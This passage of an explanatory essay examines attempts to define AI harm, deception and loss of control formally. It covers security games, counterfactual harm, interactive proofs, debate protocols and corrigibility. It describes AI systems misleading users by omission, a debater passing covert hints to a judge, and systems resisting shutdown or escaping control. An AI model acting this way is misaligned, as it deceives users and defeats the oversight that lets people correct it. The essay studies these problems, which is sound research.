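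The definition also has no security parameter, so it doesn't specify what the adversary's running time should be polynomial in or what a developer could increase to make attacks harder.

### A creative component and a checker

The main theorem concerns systems in which a creative component proposes a result and a "boring" checker accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects the result, the user gets an empty answer. Suppose φ requires results to be useful and harmless. The creative component then only has to be useful, and the checker only has to recognise harmless results. According to the theorem, if each component is complete and secure for its own task, the combination is complete and secure for φ.

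The failure rates add up. If the two components are p₁-complete and p₂-complete, the combination is p-complete for some

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

Under attack, the combination fails with probability at most (1 − p₁) + ε₁ + (1 − p₂) + ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ are upper limits on the adversary's advantage against each component. If both components are 99 per cent complete and both limits are 0.01, the combination gives acceptable results at least 98 per cent of the time in normal use and 96 per cent under attack. The proof is a reduction in which an adversary against one component simulates the other and runs any adversary that attacks the combination.

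The published proof sketch doesn't cover one case. Suppose the creative component always gives useful but dangerous advice, and the checker always rejects it. Both do their jobs perfectly, so p₁ = p₂ = 1, yet the user never gets an answer. The theorem would hold if an empty answer always satisfied φ, but then a system that never answered would also be complete and secure.

### Confidential training data

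Villa and colleagues also claim that keeping training data confidential conflicts with usefulness. In the privacy game they use, the adversary chooses all the training data except one item and offers two candidates for that item. The referee picks one with a coin toss and trains the model. The adversary then has to tell from the model which candidate the referee picked. Let δ be the most by which any efficient adversary's probability of answering correctly can exceed 1/2.

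Consider a classifier that learns from n labelled pictures of cats and dogs. If somebody swaps all the labels, it should learn to call cats "dog" and dogs "cat". Now swap the labels one picture at a time. Each swap changes one item, so it changes the probability that the classifier labels a new picture in the original way by at most 2δ. All n swaps together change it by at most 2nδ. But if the classifier learns either labelling with accuracy p, this probability has to fall from p to 1 − p. Therefore 2p − 1 ≤ 2nδ, or

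p ≤ 1/2 + nδ.

If δ is negligible, as cryptographers usually require, the classifier is hardly better than a coin toss. With 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.00001, it is right at most 60 per cent of the time. A large enough δ removes this limit. If training is differentially private with ε = 0.1 for any change to one picture, δ can be as large as 0.025, and the formula then allows any accuracy. Dwork gives a similar reason for not making ε negligible. The result doesn't show that a useful model must expose individual records.

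The argument also assumes that training works equally well whatever the labels mean. A model that had already learned the English words "cat" and "dog" might label most pictures correctly after a few examples but learn the swapped labels much more slowly.

Villa and colleagues suggest that developers remove confidential data before training, treat it differently during training, or add a condition to φ that forbids results from revealing it. Each option requires somebody to identify what is confidential, which is the same type of problem as recognising harm.

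### A winning condition that nobody can evaluate

Most of the definition's structure comes directly from encryption.

| | Semantic security | AIOracle security |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary class | every efficient algorithm | every efficient algorithm |
| Interface | the public key and a ciphertext | a choice of prompt, and whatever the flags allow |
| Winning condition | a correct value of f(m), for any f | a result that violates φ, unless ψ classes the win as trivial |
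| Baseline | the best guess without the ciphertext | 1 − p |

The difficulty is the winning condition, because Villa and colleagues state that φ is "not implementable". A referee could train the model, run the adversary and record the result, but could not tell who had won.

Semantic security also covers facts f that no algorithm can compute. But Goldwasser and Micali proved it equivalent to a game in which the referee only compares a guess with a coin toss, so nobody needs to compute f. Villa and colleagues offer no equivalent game for φ. Their reduction also works without computing φ, but a developer who wants to apply the theorem cannot confirm that the two components meet its conditions.

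There may also be no single φ. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that users, developers and regulators may disagree about φ, which they define relative to the system's design objectives. If a developer wanted a model to say that elephants can fly, saying so would satisfy φ. Goldwasser first hoped to use cryptographic tools for alignment, which people often define as making AI systems follow human values. In Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she says she doesn't know what that means, since "human values seem to be a moving target". If values change after training, a system that was 99 per cent complete when its developer tested it may no longer be.

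Even people who agreed about values could not always evaluate φ, because its only inputs are the prompt, the context and the result. Suppose a man asks an assistant for Jane Smith's current address, and the assistant finds it in public records. He could be an old friend who wants to send her a wedding invitation, or a violent former husband she moved to escape. The prompt, the developer's instructions, the search results and the answer are identical in both cases, so φ returns the same value and is wrong in one of them. Asking him why he wants the address doesn't help, since the former husband can also say he wants to send an invitation.

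A developer could set φ by average risk and forbid such answers if, say, one request in a thousand is dangerous. But φ would then describe a policy on requests for addresses rather than determine whether a particular answer was harmful. Canetti's definition could cover every environment because the environment only had to distinguish two worlds using the messages it received. Whether the answer harms Jane, however, depends on what happens in the environment afterwards.

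### People and policies as judges

Two position papers from early 2025 had already described this problem in research on language models. Schwinn and colleagues complained of "vague problem definitions". Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, compared attacks on language models with earlier attacks on image classifiers, which succeeded if the classifier gave a wrong label. Researchers have no such exact rule for deciding whether an attack has made a language model produce something "harmful".

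One way to supply φ is to ask people. Schwinn and colleagues point out that raters may disagree about what is harmful, and that their views depend on their culture and personal values. Raters may also lack the necessary knowledge. Rando and colleagues give the example of a person who must judge whether instructions for building a bomb would work. Similarly, a rater who reads the assistant's reply about Jane Smith knows no more about the man than the assistant did.

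People are also too slow to judge millions of results, so researchers often use another language model as the judge. Schwinn and colleagues reported that such judges were often only slightly more accurate than random guessing. Rando and colleagues found that many of them counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it was harmless. Better models may reduce these errors, but they wouldn't fix another problem that Rando and colleagues identify. A developer can put the same judge inside the system and block every result it flags. The system then gets a perfect score by definition, even on prompts where the judge is wrong.

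The developer could instead write a policy and define φ as compliance with it. A policy can be exact if it is narrow. Under the rule "never reveal a private person's home address", the assistant would protect Jane's address but would also have to refuse her friend. The guarantee would cover only addresses, so the assistant could still tell her former husband which gym she goes to. Broader policies bring back the original problem because somebody still has to interpret them. Rando and colleagues cite the example of a rule in OpenAI's usage policies against outputs that can "harm others".

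A policy also has to deal with trivial attacks. Rando and colleagues mention a prompt that contains harmful text and asks the model to repeat it, which reveals no meaningful weakness. In Villa and colleagues' game, ψ does not exclude this attack because the adversary has not changed the training data, so φ would have to distinguish repeated text from new text, as near access-freeness did when a user pasted in a poem.

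Some researchers think it should be easier to stop a language model from misbehaving than to make an image classifier robust. A classifier has to label every image correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain behaviour whatever the context. This argument is reasonable when the behaviour is always unacceptable, such as giving a member of the public detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. It doesn't apply to giving out an address, which is acceptable in some contexts but not in others.

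Both position papers recommend narrower problems with measurable goals. Schwinn and colleagues would test each type of harm separately, because some tests combine copyright, fairness and offensive language in one score. Such a test may count word-for-word copying as a security failure even if the model's developer never tried to prevent it. Rando and colleagues concede that exact goals don't guarantee progress, since robustness to small pixel changes remained largely unsolved after a decade.

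### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

A theory of harm might supply φ without relying on raters or a list of rules. The most widely accepted philosophical account defines harm by comparison. An action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this into a formula. They compare the person's actual well-being U with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action instead. The expected harm is the average of

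max(0, U under the default action − U under the actual action).

The maximum means that benefits to some people don't cancel harm to others. Suppose half the patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. For every 100 patients, the results are as follows.

| | Survivors among the 50 who would have lived untreated | Survivors among the 50 who would have died untreated | Total survivors |
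|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 40 | 80 |

If a life counts as 1 and the default is no treatment, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Doctors prefer treatment 1, although the death rate is the same for both. Of the 20 patients who die after treatment 2, ten would have lived without it, but nobody can observe which ten, so a particular patient's death doesn't show whether the treatment harmed them.

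Calculating the harm requires a causal model, which describes how each action leads to its outcome. Richens and colleagues proved that a fixed objective based only on the action, the context and the outcome can't replace such a model. For any such objective, under mild conditions on the person's preferences, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make maximising the objective cause unnecessary harm. φ uses even less information than such an objective, because it depends on the assistant's advice but not on what happened to the patient who followed it.

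The formula is useful when outcomes are measurable and the default is obvious. Richens and colleagues applied it to data from trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. In their model, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90 per cent and average benefit by only 2 per cent. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) applies a similar definition to programs that help experts make predictions. Such a program causes harm when an expert who would have been right alone is wrong with its help. Under certain assumptions, designers can use observed decisions to estimate or bound the average harm.

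For a general assistant, the default is much less obvious. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of a customer who decides not to tip a waiter, who would have been better off with the tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, it seems natural to say that the customer harmed him. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the customer merely failed to benefit him. The action, the alternatives and the waiter's preferences are the same in both places, so the verdict depends entirely on the default. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing a default, and accept that reasonable people can disagree. Similarly, to judge whether an assistant harms a student by declining to help with an essay, somebody has to decide whether the student was entitled to that help.

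The simple comparison also fails when a second cause would have produced the same result. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him. He would have been no better off without the heart attack, so by simple comparison it did him no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption, and it could easily arise with AI systems. Suppose one assistant gives Jane's address to her former husband, and a rival assistant would have done so if the first had refused. Both providers could claim that their own assistant harms nobody.

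Beckers and colleagues handle pre-emption with a more sophisticated definition of cause. They hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill Batman, and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived, so the heart attack caused his death. In their definition, an action harms a person if her well-being is below a default level and the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. By this test, the first assistant harmed Jane if her default is to live in safety.

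Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring only the direct effect of an action, leaving out its effect on what others do. But they describe two cases that have the same causal model and need different answers. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from stealing $2. In the other, somebody shoots Bob to save him from being tortured to death. Most people would say that the thief harmed Bob but the shooter did not. Richens and colleagues therefore use the direct effect for the theft and the total effect for the shooting. The formula doesn't determine which effect to use, so somebody has to make a moral judgement first.

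The two groups also disagree about the default. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens and colleagues' definition, an agent who takes the default action can never cause harm. If the default is to follow clinical guidelines, then by this definition a doctor who follows them and triggers a severe allergic reaction has not harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that Beckers and colleagues' definition sometimes counts harmless actions as harmful and is intractable for all but simple causal models. Beckers and colleagues accept that deciding whether an action caused harm is intractable in general, but expect the models people need in practice to have few variables. That may be true of a single road accident, but it is much less likely for an assistant that answers questions on every subject.

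People can disagree about even a small model. In another of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car swerves into a fence to avoid a stationary car, and injures its driver, Bob. The manufacturer considers only two options, and says that doing nothing would have injured him more severely. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have avoided both obstacles. The definition makes it clear that they disagree about which options belong in the model, but doesn't settle the question. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved concepts. Beckers and colleagues' examples suggest that an exact theory is possible, but gives an answer only after people have agreed on the default, the options and the value of each outcome. To use it as φ, a developer would need this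 agreement for every question a user might ask.

### Why an impossibility result can leave harm open

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that some language models have no efficient external filter that catches every harmful prompt. The proof works for almost any definition of "harmful", much as Dwork's impossibility theorem covered any rule for deciding what counts as a breach of privacy. People who disagree about harm can all accept such a result, because it applies to each of their definitions.

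A guarantee that a system is harmless can't leave the definition of harm open in the same way. No system could satisfy every possible φ, because one would reject every result. Others would conflict, such as a φ that forbids giving out Jane's address and one that forbids withholding it. The developer therefore has to choose a φ before proving anything, and the proof means little to people who would have chosen a different one.

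Semantic security protects every fact about a message, but only because all ciphertexts look alike to the eavesdropper. An assistant could offer similar protection only if its answers looked the same whatever the user asked, which would make it useless.

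## Deception: from cheating provers to debating AI systems

People who disagree about harm can often still agree about whether a statement is true. This makes deception look easier to define, and one form of it has had a cryptographic definition since the 1980s. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, described a proof as a conversation between a prover, who may have unlimited computing power, and a verifier, who must work in polynomial time. Both may toss coins. At the end, the verifier accepts or rejects the prover's statement. The conversation is an interactive proof if it meets two conditions:

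- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier, except with negligible probability.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, no prover can make the verifier accept it, except with negligible probability.

Soundness covers every possible cheating prover, so the verifier doesn't need to trust the prover or know its program. It only has to trust that its own coin tosses are random.

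### Proving that two graphs differ

A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if somebody can relabel the points of one to get the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. It is harder to show that no relabelling works, because even graphs with 20 points have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ relabellings to rule out. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson found an interactive proof for this problem, which Haber (1987), in *The Theory of Minimum-Knowledge Protocols*, sets out as follows:

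1. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, relabels its points at random and sends the result to the prover.
2. The prover states which graph it came from.
3. The verifier rejects the proof if the answer is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

Suppose one graph is four points joined in a row by three lines, and the other is a central point joined by three lines to three other points. Only the second graph has a point where three lines meet, and this stays true however the verifier relabels the points, so an honest prover always answers correctly.

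Suppose a cheat claims that two graphs differ when both are rows of four points. After a random relabelling, each is equally likely to produce any given picture, so the picture contains no information about the coin toss. The cheat guesses correctly half the time and passes all 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. Unlimited computing power doesn't help him, just as it didn't help against the one-time pad. The verifier must keep the coin toss secret, since a cheat who saw it would pass every round.

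Gilles Brassard, David Chaum and Claude Crépeau proposed a weaker kind of proof, called an argument, which is sound only against efficient provers. Canetti and Fischlin's proof that a network contains a certain route would become an argument if the prover used the commitment scheme from the auction. Alice committed there to a bid of 5, using the random number 16. Because 2⁸ mod 23 is 3, she could also open that commitment as a bid of 6, using the random number 8. Nobody knows an efficient way to find a second opening when the prime has hundreds of digits, but a prover with unlimited time could find one. The prover could then open each commitment however the verifier's coin required, and convince the verifier of a false statement.

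### Two debaters and a judge

A person who asks an advanced AI system a hard question may be unable to check the answer, much like a verifier facing a more powerful prover. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using a second system to help the person judge. Two AI systems each give an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most useful true information, and developers train each system to win. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

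For example, Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers up to 1,000. There are 168, but a judge who doesn't want to test a thousand numbers can't tell that she is wrong. Alice must also state how many of the primes are in each half of the range. If she correctly gives 95 for the numbers up to 500, she has to claim 74 for the rest instead of the true 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice divides her claim about it in two, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. This takes about ten rounds. For a range of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, it would take about 300.

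Irving and colleagues used this idea to compare debate with other kinds of supervision. A judge who works alone in polynomial time can answer questions in the class P. A judge who checks a solution proposed by a single AI system can answer questions in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

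Debate's guarantee differs from soundness because it depends on the opponent. In the graph proof, the verifier catches a liar by using random coin flips, whereas a debate judge relies on the other debater to expose a false answer and may accept it if that debater is weak or also lying. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would make honesty the best strategy for both debaters.

"AI safety via debate" reports one formal experiment, which used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a program trained to recognise a digit from six of its non-zero pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. In the debate, two debaters could see the whole picture. One named the correct digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had six. The honest debater won for 88.9 per cent of the pictures, where a win meant beating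 all nine possible lies. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent.

When the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance, the honest debater's success rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four. The experiment made lying harder than it would be in conversation, because a debater could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't misreport them.

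### Making honesty affordable

In the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need exponentially many steps to find the winning argument, which no real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited time. It also models human judgement as a black box that answers questions. Some famous theorems about interactive proofs fail when a computation depends on a black box, but the paper shows that competition between two debaters can still make verification efficient.

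In their method, Alice writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. If she has drafted a long contract, she justifies every clause. Bob then points to one step that he thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

That number can still be large. Different people may answer the same question differently, so in one version of the protocol Alice states the probability of each answer. If Bob objects, the judge estimates the probability by asking the question repeatedly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the number of samples required as 192d² log 100, where d = 150K and K measures how much small changes in people's judgements can affect the final answer. If K is 1 and the disputed step is a human judgement, the judge needs roughly 20 million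 answers. A sharper analysis might reduce this, but a developer can't assume that a constant number of answers will be small.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose Alice claims to have done a calculation of about a million simple steps, and writes down the result of each. Bob names a step whose result doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge needs to read only 23 bits: 20 for the number of the step and three for its inputs and result. In general, for any problem that debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge applies an exact rule without error.

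### Flaws that neither side can find

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. A programmer who used the 2023 method would have to explain every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. It would be less work for Alice to divide her claim into parts and expand only the part that Bob challenges, as in the debate about primes. But Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a liar can divide a false claim so that both debaters know it contains a flaw and neither can find it.

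Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows N has factors but doesn't reveal them. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √N into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor of N. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. If Bob has no better method than guessing, he picks the right range one time in ten, and Alice then divides that range into ten more. The judge could also run the fast test here, but would have no such shortcut for many other questions. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that arguments like Alice's arose naturally in earlier experiments.

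Their solution lets Bob be uncertain. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part and claim that Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right and loses the same amount if she is wrong.

In the example, Bob gives each of the ten claims a probability of 0.9. If Alice picks one at random and bets that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help her if she can't find it either.

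The full protocol repeats this over several levels. At each level before the last, it checks Bob's probability for a claim against his probabilities for the claim's parts. At the last level, it checks his estimate against human judgement. Alice also receives a starting reward that depends on how well her original answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

### What the theorem assumes

The guarantee for honest provers applies only if small errors about the parts can't greatly affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the chance of error in each part is at most ε, the chance of error in the conclusion is at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two thirds of them did, ρ is 4. For a proof that needs all ten of its steps, ρ is 10, because the ten chances of error can add up.

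For a debate of depth d, the theorem has two parts:

- An honest Alice who can answer every part of a stable argument has an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does.
- For any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward to at most P(her answer is correct)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/256. If she answers only half the questions correctly, Bob can hold her average reward to about 1/512 plus η. If ρ is 10 instead, the honest reward may be as small as 1/10,000, so a developer would need many more debates to tell honesty from lying.

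Bob needs more computing power than Alice, and the amount grows with 1/η² and with q2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts at each level. The factor 2³𐞥 is 64 for two parts and about a billion for ten. The theorem is also about averages, so the judge can still get individual questions wrong. If an honest Alice knows only an unstable argument for a true answer, the protocol may reject the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer error and suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims.

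An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the current version is from July 2026. It is not yet known whether language models can learn to play this game. Debates with language models as both debaters and judge showed some positive signs on standard datasets, but those experiments came before this protocol.

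### Forecasts that no available test can fault

Bob's probabilities can be wrong, as long as Alice can't find the errors. In 2021 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined a similar property for forecasts in general, called outcome indistinguishability. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the forecast had been right.

Let x be a situation, g(x) the true probabilities of its outcomes and h(x) the forecast. A test f looks at the situation, an outcome z and the forecast, and returns a number between −1 and 1. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use, the forecasts pass if, for every test f in a fixed class,

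|E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z drawn from g(x) − E[f(x, z, h(x))] with z drawn from h(x)| < δ,

where E is the average over situations and outcomes.

Suppose half the days in a town have dark clouds, and it rains on exactly those days. A forecaster gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day. The forecaster passes a test that only counts rainy days, since it rains half the time in both the real weather and weather drawn from the forecasts. A second test returns 1 if there are dark clouds and rain, and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.5 for the real weather but 0.25 for weather drawn from the forecasts, so the forecaster fails. Anyone can estimate the real-weather average from a record of the weather, without knowing the true probability of rain on any day.

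This is Goldwasser and Micali's idea applied to forecasts, with a fixed class of tests as the adversaries. In the debate, the class consists of tests based on Alice's own strategy. The proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them whenever a test in the class can distinguish them from the truth. It shows that this can happen only a limited number of times. But each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure. The proof shows that a suitable strategy for Bob exists, but training would have to find one.

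Outcome indistinguishability also lets us judge a forecaster without knowing its motives. However, a forecaster that saw the clouds and kept quiet about them would pass if no test in the class used the clouds. The definition rules out errors that the tests can find, but it doesn't require a forecaster to reveal what it knows.

### True answers that mislead

Withholding information is a common way to deceive people. Suppose ten trials have tested a drug that doesn't work. Three found a benefit by chance, and seven found none. A patient asks an AI assistant about the drug, and it answers, "Three trials found a benefit." The answer is true, but it leaves out the other seven trials, so she concludes that the drug works.

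This doesn't violate soundness, which covers only the statement that the verifier accepts. Here that statement is about three trials and is true, and the patient inferred the false one herself. A designer could instead require a proof that the drug works, which the assistant couldn't give. But somebody has to choose that statement beforehand, and the patient may not know what to ask. For example, the drug might work but be dangerous when combined with another she takes.

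Soundness also requires the chosen statement to be definitely true or false. Scott Aaronson, who worked on AI alignment at OpenAI, says the team there hoped to use theorems about interactive proofs to make a powerful AI system tell the truth. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he points out that these theorems require the statement to be expressed mathematically. Nobody knows how to do that for "this AI will be nice and will do what I want", and he suggests that working it out may be most of the problem.

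Doubly-efficient debate doesn't need a mathematical version because human judgement settles each step. But this changes what the theorem guarantees. If people would confidently give the wrong answer to a question, that answer counts as correct in the model, and an AI system that exploits their mistake doesn't count as cheating.

The verifier in an interactive proof is also a fixed program whose response to every message is known, whereas a human judge may respond to flattery or the order of the arguments. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They suggested using several judges, training them, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. Any of these might help, but none gives the designer the exact description of the judge that a proof would need.

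A debate can expose some misleading answers, since an opponent could win by mentioning the other seven trials. Irving and colleagues also proposed telling the judge to punish statements that the opponent shows to be misleading. But this works only if the opponent knows about the omission and the judge considers it important.

Holland and colleagues studied a debater, Alice, who wins honestly while also using the debate for another purpose. In the 2023 protocol with probabilities, the judge rules against Alice only if her stated probability differs from the judge's estimate by at least 1/(4d), which is 1/600 when d = 150. If the true probability at some step is 0.5, she can state 0.501 to hint at one thing or 0.499 to hint at its opposite, with little risk of losing. A single hint reveals almost nothing, but the total information grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of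 the bias, until she has revealed everything she wanted to.

They proposed a further check for persistent bias across several rounds, which limits this method of sending hints but doesn't prevent all hidden communication. Their result is theoretical, and it measures how much information reaches the judge. That information need not be false, and the judge need not notice it. This is still a serious problem for anyone who treats a correct verdict as proof that a debate was safe, because hints can get through even when every statement is accurate enough to pass and the verdict is right.

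### Definitions based on intention

Philosophers usually define deception by what the deceiver intends, and in 2023 Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues formalized this approach for AI systems. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other to believe the proposition, the proposition is false, and the deceiver doesn't believe it. The definition doesn't require the deceiver to make a false statement, so it can cover the answer about three trials.

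They defined belief and intention in terms of behaviour. Roughly, an agent believes something if it acts as it would after observing that it was true. It intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, so that it would have no reason to prefer that action if the effect were guaranteed anyway. Suppose the assistant mentions all ten trials when the patient is already certain to believe in the drug, but only three when she has doubts. This suggests that it leaves out the other seven to persuade her.

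Soundness and the intention-based definition classify some cases differently. Suppose again that the drug doesn't work and that each of these answers leads the patient to believe it does.

| Answer | Does it violate soundness? | Is it deception under the definition of Ward and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| "The drug works", from an assistant that doesn't believe it and wants her to | yes | yes |
| "The drug works", from an assistant that is mistaken | yes | no |
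| "Three trials found that the drug works", from an assistant that wants her to draw the false conclusion | no | yes |
| "Three trials found that the drug works", from an assistant with no such aim | no | no |

A patient has reason to care about all four, since each leaves her with the same false belief. Soundness protects her from false statements whatever the motive, which helps if nobody can determine an AI system's motives. The intention-based definition is closer to what people mean by deception, and it covers deliberate omissions. Neither definition covers the assistant that accidentally misleads her with a true answer.

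Unlike soundness, the definition by Ward and colleagues classifies what one agent does to another in a particular situation. It could therefore serve as a winning condition for a security game, but it doesn't by itself specify which AI systems a guarantee would cover, what they could see and do, or how often a user would have been misled without them. A referee would also have to find out what the assistant believed and why it chose its words. Researchers can change a language model's prompt and compare the answers, which is a more exact test than they could ever run on a person. But the new prompt may change more than the one belief they wanted to vary.

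### The shortage of labelled cases

Developers could build a detector that looks for signs of deception in a system's answers or internal workings, instead of proving that the system doesn't deceive. To test the detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In 2025 Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda argued that researchers don't yet have suitable examples and face serious obstacles to collecting them. They considered several workarounds and found them useful but insufficient on their own.

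A language model that falsely tells a patient a drug works may be trying to mislead her, repeating an error from its training data, or playing a salesman because something in the prompt suggested that role. Its words can be identical in all three cases. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and label its answers as lies, but a model that lies on request may work differently from one that lies to achieve its own aim.

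Interactive proofs have no such shortage. Anyone can draw a graph, relabel its points and have a prover claim that the two versions aren't isomorphic. Researchers can produce as many examples this way as they want and be certain that each is cheating, because the label depends only on the graphs. To label a model's statement as intentional deception, they would need to know what happened inside the model, which is what the detector is supposed to find out. A detector trained on lies that researchers had requested might score perfectly on more of the same by recognising that a model was following an instruction to lie.

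## Loss of control: when the system itself is the adversary

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear common definition of loss of control, either in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. California's Senate Bill 53 already uses the term, including loss of control among the incidents that developers of the most advanced AI systems should report. Loss of control should still be easier to define than deception, because researchers can observe whether a system stops when they switch it off, but often can't observe whether it means to deceive them.

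### Three definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible (quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) required only "no clear path to regaining control". Turning the newer definition into a winning condition would require defining control and deciding which costs are extreme. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that earlier work explains how people might lose control but doesn't define control.

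*What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, starts from behaviour such as resisting shutdown, escaping from an operating environment and seeking unauthorised resources. An AI system has "gone rogue" if it does such things and neither its user nor its designer intended it to. Loss of control is the extreme case, in which rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet. Carlsmith excludes power that people hand over voluntarily. A referee would therefore need to know what the designer intended, who is dominant, and whether people gave up power freely.

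The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is the closest of the three to a security game, because a referee can give an order and check whether the system obeys. But an ability also covers orders that nobody has given yet, and "reliably" needs a numerical threshold. That threshold would depend on the system's use, since obeying 99 per cent of shutdown orders might be acceptable in a toy but not in a power station.

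Suppose a country lets an AI system run its electricity grid, and after twenty years no engineer understands the system well enough to change it. Under the EU's wording, people have lost control because they can no longer modify the system. They have probably also lost control under the 2026 report's definition, if rebuilding the grid's controls would be extremely costly. Under Carlsmith's definition they haven't, because they handed over the grid voluntarily and the system has not gone rogue.

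### Five criteria for accepting correction

In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues proposed a narrower property, corrigibility, which concerns how a system responds when people try to correct it. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five criteria as follows:

1. The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
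3. It does not try to press the button itself, or get somebody else to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The second and third criteria are hard to meet together. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for finishing a task. It does better by blocking the shutdown button if shutdown earns it nothing, and by pressing the button itself if shutdown earns it 12. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), this indifference was the best that Soares and colleagues could achieve.

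Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a robot design that would give the robot an incentive to preserve people's ability to switch it off. Their robot tries to do what is best for its owner but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the owner decide.

Suppose the robot is about to throw out a box of old papers. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner, and a 40 per cent chance that she needs them, in which case it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot first asks the owner, and she always decides correctly, it throws the papers out only when they are rubbish, which is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. Asking has the highest average value, so the robot asks.

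The result changes if the owner makes mistakes. The table shows the average value of each choice when she decides wrongly at a fixed rate.

| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Acts at once | Asks an owner who is never wrong | Asks an owner who is wrong 10% of the time | Asks an owner who is wrong 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
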